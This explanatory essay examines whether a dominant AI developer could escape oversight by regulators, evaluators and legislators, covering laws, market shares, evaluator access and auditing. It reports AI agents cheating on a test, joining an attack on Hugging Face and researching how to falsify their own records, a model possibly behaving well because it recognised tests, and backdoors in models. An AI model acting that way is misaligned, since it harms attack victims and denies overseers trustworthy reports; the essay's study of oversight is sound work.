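# Whether a dominant AI developer could escape outside oversight

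## What would escaping outside oversight mean?

An AI company is under outside oversight when people who do not answer to it can learn what it does, judge it, and make it stop or change. These people include regulators, courts, legislators, journalists and independent testers. Debate about this oversight mostly concerns the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the three leading companies are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

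Whether an AI developer could escape oversight depends on the law and its position in the market. If rivals are close behind, customers can leave and a government can buy elsewhere. A dominant developer is so far ahead that customers and governments have no close substitute for its models. Some people expect that a company in that position would use its freedom to be careful, while others expect that it would no longer have to answer to anyone.

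### Seeing, judging and imposing consequences

The idea that oversight rests on three abilities comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to report and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the account and judge the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences if the judgment is negative. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic work, describes these three steps as the usual breakdown of the relationship.

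Two of Bovens's points apply well to AI. The first is that transparency alone is not accountability, because a company can publish a document that nobody in particular has to examine. The second is that the actor must at least face the possibility of consequences, since otherwise it is only handing over information without commitment. Some scholars disagree and think that reporting and debate are enough. For Bovens, consequences could include fines, vetoes or a ruined reputation, and the body that finds the fault doesn't have to be the one that punishes it. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a problem and leave parliament to act.

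Bovens was writing about public bodies, and mostly about scrutiny after the fact. Oversight of AI has to start earlier, because some of the harms people fear would be hard to undo. The third ability therefore includes halting a model before anything has gone wrong.

A company could obey every law and still escape outside oversight. Suppose a firm called Halvard has a model two years ahead of anyone else's. It publishes the safety plan that the law requires and reports every incident on time. Outside testers get ten days with a version that Halvard picks. They suspect that the model could help someone attack a power grid, and they ask for records that the law does not require Halvard to share. Halvard declines. The regulator's six engineers read the testers' note and Halvard's long reply and cannot tell who is right. A minister could order the model's withdrawal, but the tax office and most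 hospitals depend on it and have no substitute, so the minister leaves it in use and asks for another report.

Halvard has broken no rule and told no lies. Outsiders saw only part of what it was doing, could not judge what they saw, and had no threat they were willing to carry out. Escape in this sense is a matter of degree, and the weaknesses compound. A regulator has little to judge if it cannot see what a developer is doing, and without a sound judgment it will struggle to defend a penalty in court.

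### The binding rules

A real Halvard would have to obey only a few laws, all of them new. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It also lets the European Commission demand documents, test a model and, as a last resort, order its withdrawal. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and a comparable Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register, publish their frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer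 to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also let a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The United States has no federal statute of this kind, though Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September. Federal officials have instead used powers meant for other purposes, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, an episode described in Axios'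 *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

### Two claims about a secure lead

The hopeful claim is that a developer with a secure lead would have more time and money for safety. When two companies are weeks apart, the more careful one can lose its place, along with customers and investors, by spending an extra month on testing. A company two years ahead could spend six months on tests and still be first. It could also charge more and spend some of the profit on safety research. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, supplied one premise of this argument. She told Axios that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", and that any check required before release is therefore likely to be rushed. She did not conclude that a secure lead would help. She proposed assessing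 each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of treating release as the main checkpoint.

The opposing claim is that competition makes a company answerable as well as hurried. The company has to satisfy customers who can leave, and a government with other suppliers can be strict with it. Competitors and business partners also watch each other, and some have the skill to notice a fault. Axios reported that the action against Anthropic in June began when Amazon, which develops its own models, told US officials about a way around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models. A developer with no close rival would have fewer such companies watching it.

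The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, raises a version of this worry about large technology firms in general. It argues that these firms lock customers into their products, bend the law in their favour, co-opt political processes and tie their fortunes to national industrial strategy, and that they have enough money to survive losses that would bankrupt a smaller firm. The argument is about Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as they were in 2025. It doesn't directly cover a single developer with an unmatched model, but all the mechanisms it describes would be available to such a developer.

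The two claims can both be true, because one is about what a company with a long lead could choose to do and the other is about what anyone else could make it do. A dominant developer might be scrupulous for years while outside oversight of it weakened, and nobody would notice until its managers changed or its finances got worse. A lead gives a company time to be careful but no reason to use it that way, so the dispute is largely about how far to trust a company to be careful when nothing forces it to be.

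### Size, technical lead and lack of substitutes

People who call an AI company "dominant" can mean at least three things, and each bears on oversight differently.

Size is the most familiar way to escape oversight. A very large company can absorb fines, hire lobbyists and offer its models to people who already use its other products, even if those models are not the best. The AI Now Institute argued that as models become interchangeable, the advantage passes to companies that own the data centres and the routes to customers, such as office software or a search engine. Its evidence included the stock market's reaction in January 2025 to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by almost 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

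A developer has a technical lead when its models are more capable than its competitors' models. This mainly threatens outsiders' ability to judge the developer's systems, since the people who best understand a new system are likely to work for its developer. But a lead may be brief, and many customers will be content with the second-best model if it costs less.

A developer is dominant when its customers lack substitutes. This most directly weakens the power to impose consequences, because a government will hesitate to shut off something it cannot replace. The number of substitutes depends on the buyer. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot has dozens of options, while a military that has spent two years clearing one model for classified work may have only that one, even if the model is unremarkable and its maker is small.

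### The market in December 2026

No developer is dominant at present. Among released models, the lead is small and changes hands. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on the index, with Google three points behind. In the 11 November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, five points above October's best. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because in data that Epoch AI published in May, the confidence interval for one leading model, GPT-5.5, spanned about ten points. The leader also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from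 fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

The leading developers are also only months ahead of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can download and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The flagship releases since 2024 that Raschka singled out were roughly two to six months behind, with no clear trend. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity, and a UK government institute estimated four to seven, according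 to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Leads this short do not look like a durable moat, an advantage that rivals cannot copy or overtake for years.

There are two reasons for caution about that conclusion. First, Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a developer could be further ahead than public tests can show. Second, a substitute has to be acceptable to its users as well as capable. For a US agency unwilling to use Chinese software, the nearest model it could run without a supplier's continuing consent was the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind.

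Market shares are more lopsided, and estimates of them differ. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimated how companies divide their spending on direct access to models through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which had the largest share in its estimate. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payment records from US businesses that manage spending through the firm Ramp. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

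| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of enterprise API spending, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of businesses on Ramp paying the company, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given | Kharazian |
| Share of enterprises naming its agent platform as primary, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |
| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 23 October 2026 | 169 | 169 | 166 | Mantell and Stewart |

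Anthropic's 55% looks closest to dominance, up from 40% a year earlier. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending, which suggests that customers will pay a good deal for models that are a few months ahead. If that lead grew, spending might well concentrate further.

Still, a developer can have a large share even when its customers have plenty of substitutes, and Kharazian's figures allow a rough check of whether they do. Only 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid for AI. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both, or about half of those that paid for AI. A customer with two suppliers can presumably move work between them easily. The average price of processing a given amount of text also fell by 21% in a month. Some of that may reflect customers switching to cheaper models,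 but one would not expect such a drop from a seller without competition. Kharazian also expects Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to become a third strong competitor, as the share of businesses paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%.

Asking whether a dominant developer could escape oversight therefore means asking what would happen if one company pulled years ahead. Today's cases are only partial evidence, and failures of oversight are more informative than successes. When US officials forced Anthropic's models offline in June, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google, so the episode is weak evidence of what officials would dare to do if customers had no alternative. But if outsiders cannot properly check a company that has two close rivals, a longer lead would probably make their job harder, unless having only one company to watch helped a lot.

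## Can outside evaluators judge a company that controls their access?

An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer, private or governmental, that tests its models or examines its safety practices. To find a danger before the public is exposed to it, an evaluator needs pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before customers can use it. No US federal law requires developers to grant it, so the developer usually decides which version the evaluator gets and for how long, and often has a say in what the public reads afterwards. Some real evaluators have had worse access than the imaginary testers at Halvard, who had ten days with a version that Halvard picked.

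### What an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that evaluators can have to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). White-box access lets them see everything, including the internal signals the model produces as it works. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

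Evaluators need the right version of the model, however deep their access is. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a test of an early version may describe a model that no customer will ever use. The software around the model also matters. A model that fails at a hacking task in a chat window may succeed once it can run programs, look things up and try again, so an evaluator who is given only the bare model can honestly report that it is weak.

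Evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards. Most released models refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters catch some of what gets past the refusals. If an evaluator asks for help with a biological weapon and the model refuses, the evaluator learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have helped. Anyone who finds a way around the refusal can still get whatever dangerous information the model can provide. To measure that capability, evaluators need the filters switched off and a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

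Usage limits can prevent an evaluator from finding a danger. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack on one attempt in a hundred, and that each attempt is independent. An evaluator who can make *n* attempts will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 50 attempts that is about 39%, so the evaluator will probably see none. It takes about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%. A criminal who used stolen accounts to make 5,000 attempts would expect about 50 successes. Even if an evaluator sees 50 failures in a row, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 6%. Grey-box access helps because an evaluator who can read the probabilities behind an answer needs fewer attempts to estimate how often a bad one would appear.

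Some dangers hardly show up in a model's answers. A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, and nobody can try every phrase. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model or interfering with its internal signals revealed capabilities that ordinary questioning had missed. More time would not have made up for the lack of such access. In their view, one kind of access mostly can't replace another, and black-box testers, who can only question the model, can miss a backdoor even if they have read every document the company owns.

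With less than about three weeks, evaluators mostly run tests they already have. They don't have time to design new ones for an unfamiliar ability, build the software that would let the model show what it can do, or find out whether a failure came from the model or from a bug. They therefore tend to underestimate the model, and the error is likely to be largest for models that differ most from earlier ones.

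Internal documents help evaluators decide what to test. A company knows what its training data contained, which of its own tests gave worrying results and how often its filters fail. Without those records, evaluators may spend their few days on questions the company has already answered. Records can also show whether a model's good behaviour in a test is real. Apollo Research, an evaluator in London, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived its testers, but said the model may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Companies sometimes offer an assurance instead of the documents. In one case, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That assurance is some evidence, because a false one would embarrass OpenAI, but METR could not check it.

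Evaluators also need freedom to publish. Suppose Halvard invites four evaluators under confidentiality agreements, and one of them finds that the model can plan an attack on a power grid. If Halvard chooses which findings appear, the public reads only the other three reports, which are accurate and reassuring. Readers would need to know that a fourth evaluation took place and what limits the other three evaluators worked under.

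### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators were still complaining about these terms in July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and reached its usage cap before they had finished. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side."

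Apart from Chan, the testers who complained of short deadlines were anonymous, and Axios did not say how many there were. But published records support their complaint. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations.

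Whether a dominant developer would give evaluators more time depends partly on why deadlines are so short now. One explanation is the race between companies. A developer that gives evaluators another month may lose its lead to a rival, so on this view a dominant developer could allow the extra month. Chan instead described short windows and limited connections as "downstream" of voluntary access, which a secure lead would not change. Dominance could even make things worse, since an evaluator who loses the favour of one company today can still work with two others, but might have no such alternative to a dominant developer.

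Both explanations are probably partly true. The race makes even a willing company hurry, and an evaluator can't insist on more time because access is voluntary. A dominant developer might well offer longer windows, at least while its managers wanted the advice. But it would be under less pressure to offer any access, because customers could no longer compare it with a competitor that let evaluators in.

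### The developers' reasons for limits

Developers can fairly reply that they invite more scrutiny than the law requires. Charnock and colleagues cite documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include outside tests in their pre-release assessments, and others in which OpenAI and Anthropic used such tests to improve their safeguards. A company seeking only reassurance would have little reason to ask outsiders to try to break its filters.

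Companies also have real security reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model has a tool that criminals would pay for. Leaked details of how the filters work, and how testers got past them, would help attackers. Researchers have shown that the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal parts of its design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct more of it. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Company staff also have to manage the evaluators, often in the busy weeks before a release.

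Charnock and colleagues think that companies could deal with most of these risks by borrowing safeguards from other industries. Evaluators can work at the company's offices, or through a connection that lets them run deep tests without holding a copy of the model. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each evaluator opened. This seems right for leaks of the model itself but is less convincing for know-how, because an evaluator who has understood a training method will still know it after their access ends.

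A dominant developer would have a stronger security argument for limiting access. If nobody else could match its model, a leak would do more damage to the company and perhaps to its government, and officials would more readily agree that few people should have access. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company limits access for security or convenience, because the company also restricts the evidence that would settle the question.

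### METR at OpenAI

The best recent test of what outsiders can learn with a company's consent is METR's investigation of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. In July 2026, the agents took part in an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR then investigated how the agents had behaved and reasoned, and on 26 August it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

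METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, without a commission from any regulator. Two of its staff went to OpenAI's offices with a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no fee. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions from a list METR had published earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

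The agreement left out three topics on METR's earlier list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans for repair. A regulator would arguably care most about these subjects. Even an excellent account of what the agents did in one fortnight can leave open whether the company can safely be trusted with the next model.

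Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered their questions in some depth. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model in the incident, a research model that OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers too.

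The investigation also shows that evaluators' conclusions can depend heavily on how long they visit. METR had planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all, because the investigators had pointed out gaps in the data. During the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they got a much broader set and revised the report substantially. In one small correction, they learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of the agents' project, was an agent's name. If OpenAI had held to the original two days, METR would have published a less detailed and less accurate report without readers being able to tell.

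Six days were far too few for three people to read the records, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. So the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI had supplied the evidence, the computing and the model that did much of the reading. This hardly seems OpenAI's fault, since METR asked for the help and praised the company for giving it. But an evaluator reading a leading developer's records at this scale will need a capable model, and if one company were far ahead, the most capable model would be that company's own.

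OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report to the company, and removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. As a partial remedy, the two sides agreed that METR would state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the conclusions without saying so. METR stated that it had not. Readers who trust METR can therefore assume that any undisclosed cuts were not important to the conclusions, but they cannot see what was cut.

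In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR needs good relations with developers and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this concern affected judgment calls in the drafting and the negotiations over redaction, though they stood by their substantive findings. Chan had described the same pressure to Axios a month earlier. It affected Wijk and colleagues even though they took no fee and were trying to resist it.

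The report described hundreds of agents cooperating to cheat on a test, joining an attack that they recognised as outside their task, and researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. So access that depends on a company's consent can still produce findings that embarrass it. But the circumstances favoured disclosure in this case, because Hugging Face, the victim, had published its own timeline, OpenAI had already spoken publicly about the incident, and silence would have looked bad. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate and writes its own conclusions, whether or not the airline likes them. METR had no comparable powers and depended on employees who were willing to talk. That dependence became somewhat more concerning in October when, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed three safety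 researchers in a dispute that one of them linked to his communications with METR.

### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators have several sources of support, and each creates a different kind of dependence. Government bodies depend on public budgets. METR refuses payment from developers for independent assessments but accepts free use of their models. For a large investigation, that access is worth more than many small charities spend in a year. Commercial testing companies need clients, and the obvious ones are the developers.

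Testing is becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test that would require a model to find serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his company would have to buy such flaws on a market where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. An evaluator with costs like these will find it hard to fund its work through donations.

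Economists have tested whether it matters who pays the auditor, in a much older line of work than AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing the client.

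The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed the rules. The experimenters randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. The auditor's fee was fixed and came from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the audit, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

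Duflo and colleagues found that under the usual rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit regardless of actual emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but re-measurement found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Emissions at the plants with reformed audits also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Honest reports changed the companies' behaviour, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to act on them.

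Auditors in the experiment's reformed group got all the changes at once, except for a bonus added in the second year, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool or the fear of a second measurement. A government that copied only one part might not see the same improvement.

Some of this should carry over to AI. The conflict of interest is of the same kind, and it does not require bribery or bad character. The auditors in Gujarat only had to know who would choose the next year's auditor. AI evaluators have a similar reason to be lenient even if they take no money, because they depend on the developer for access much as auditors depend on their clients for fees.

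Other features of the Gujarat experiment are harder to apply to AI. Smoke has an agreed unit and a legal limit, and two engineers with working instruments should get about the same reading. There is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, so two evaluators who disagree may have asked different questions. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a sizeable pool of auditors, while only a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can test them. Finally, the plants in Gujarat let their auditors in. Paying AI evaluators from a common pool would remove one reason for leniency, but they would still depend on the developers for access.

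### Rules that would open the door

Governments have tried or proposed several ways to have models tested without the developer's permission. The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can test a model if a company's documents leave doubt about its compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a technical connection or other means. A company that refuses faces a fine. Evaluators therefore don't have to rely on the company's goodwill, but the Commission needs a reason to investigate, and the Act does not require every model to pass an official test before release.

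Routine testing in the EU depends more on the Code of Practice. Developers who sign it promise evaluators "appropriate" access, a term open to many interpretations. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to define it. Black-box access with a little information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with more substantial records for a large jump in ability. White-box access with full records would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. Under the code, developers still choose their own evaluators, and a developer is excused from appointing any if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

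The United States relies on agreements with developers to test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office within the Commerce Department's standards agency, made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk, and said that it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, which would meet one of the evaluators' main needs. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported. These are signs of a working relationship, but the government has already renegotiated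 agreements once when its priorities changed, and a company could presumably ask to do the same.

An executive order of June 2026 built a larger voluntary scheme around this kind of testing. It told officials to set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities, and to invite developers to share such models with the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order expressly forbids using it to create a mandatory licence or permit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the framework should also include rules to protect developers' intellectual property and keep their information confidential, and its assessments may draw on CAISI's existing work.

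The order sets a maximum of 30 days, whereas the European code sets a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. A company that offered the US government only three days would therefore comply with the order. Politics helps to explain the order's caution. President Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier version in May, and PBS News quoted him as saying that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the country's lead over China and everybody else. If one company accounted for most of such a lead, it could expect others to make the same argument on its behalf.

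A stricter proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Its heaviest duties would apply to "very large" developers, which over three years have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would entitle the verifier to access unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needed. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored.

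Several provisions in the bill address problems that METR ran into. The verifier would have to report any significant limit on its access, such as a short visit or missing data. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or check earlier findings. This resembles the second measurement in Gujarat, though the bill does not require the Department to order extra assessments or to choose them at random.

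Unlike the Gujarat model, the bill would let each developer hire a licensed verifier "of its choice", according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill. He sees competition between verifiers as a strength. He argues that developers would avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and that a verifier that did biased or shoddy work would lose its licence.

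His argument is sound about speed and competence, which a paying client can judge and will reward. It is weaker about severity, because a developer may also prefer the verifier that finds the least. In Gujarat, that preference was enough to spoil most of the readings. The threat to a verifier's licence would have little effect unless the Commerce Department could recognise a bad report, which would require repeating some of the work. The bill's sponsors seem aware of the danger. Verifiers would have to certify that they have no conflicts of interest, and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

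| Arrangement | Must the developer give access? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes, when the Commission opens an evaluation | European Commission | No fixed period |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for developers that have signed | Developer | At least 20 working days for most evaluations |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | The government runs the scheme | Up to 30 days |
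| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Yes, for very large developers | Developer, from licensed organisations | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |

The obvious amendment is to have the government assign the verifier and collect the fee. Trahan has released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on 19 November.

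Assigning verifiers to developers would matter more if one developer became dominant. Today a verifier that lost OpenAI as a client might still win Anthropic or Google. With a single very large developer, every licensed verifier would compete for the same contract, and the losers might have no comparable work until the developer next switched verifiers. A government that assigned verifiers in rotation could keep several of them in business and let each check the previous one's findings. Pooling developers' fees would help little with only one contributor, but the developer could pay a compulsory levy whose size it did not control, or taxpayers could cover the cost. Either way, the verifier would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill for its income, though it would still need the developer's staff to show it where the records were.

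## Who outside the leading companies has the expertise to check them?

An evaluator with full access to a model still needs people who can understand what they find. Few people have worked closely with frontier models, and the companies that build the models employ many of those who have.

### Where the experts work

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety researchers. In March, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Companies define safety work differently, so the total could be quite inaccurate. It also leaves out engineers who train the models and may know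 their faults better than anyone on a safety team.

Perhaps 600 people worldwide did technical safety research in 2025, including those at the companies. Taken at face value, this figure and the count for the four companies would put about 60% of the field at those companies, but the two are hard to compare because they cover different years and probably different kinds of work. Universities also have many capable researchers, though few of them have seen the internals of a leading company's model.

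Britain has the strongest government team, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It has more than 100 technical staff by its own count, about half the size of OpenAI's safety workforce. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described staff who had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in worse shape. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November, Burke's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing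 its research. Two former officials told Burke that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI plan asks of it and $26 million for a minimal version, both far more than it has.

| Employer | Staff | Yearly budget | Pay | Source |
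|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading developers | About 373 in full-time safety work | Not given | Some packages worth millions of dollars | Mentat; The New York Times |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million | Up to about $195,000, except for senior leaders | UK AISI; The New York Times |
| CAISI | Less than a third of UK AISI's | $10 million, or about $15 million with a temporary loan | About $195,000, as a midpoint for planning | Transformer; IFP |

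The British budget in the table is inferred from two comparisons that roughly agree. Burke put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million, while Transformer put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or just under $90 million. According to IFP, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending.

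The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025. That total is a poor guide to how many could examine a model in technical detail, because it included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe.

Low salaries are a problem mainly for governments. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, so a well-funded nonprofit can apparently match them. But it can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing developer can be worth far more than a salary.

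### How scarce expertise weakens oversight

Officials can't ask about dangers they haven't heard of. According to IFP, competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about their models secret, and what becomes public tends to circulate among specialists. Briefings for policymakers are rare and usually general. IFP said, for example, that nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

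Some legislators' staff can evidently master the technical details of AI models, but they cannot ask about a method known only inside the company. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in its Astra model would affect oversight of its agents. Both terms concern ways for a model to do more of its reasoning in internal signals that people cannot easily read. The senator's staff could draw on public information, because OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and the press had reported on the technique a week earlier.

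A company may also answer a good question poorly. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs from several cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI referred him to, among other things, METR's investigation, whose scope the company had helped to set. Casar's office (2026) later called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs.

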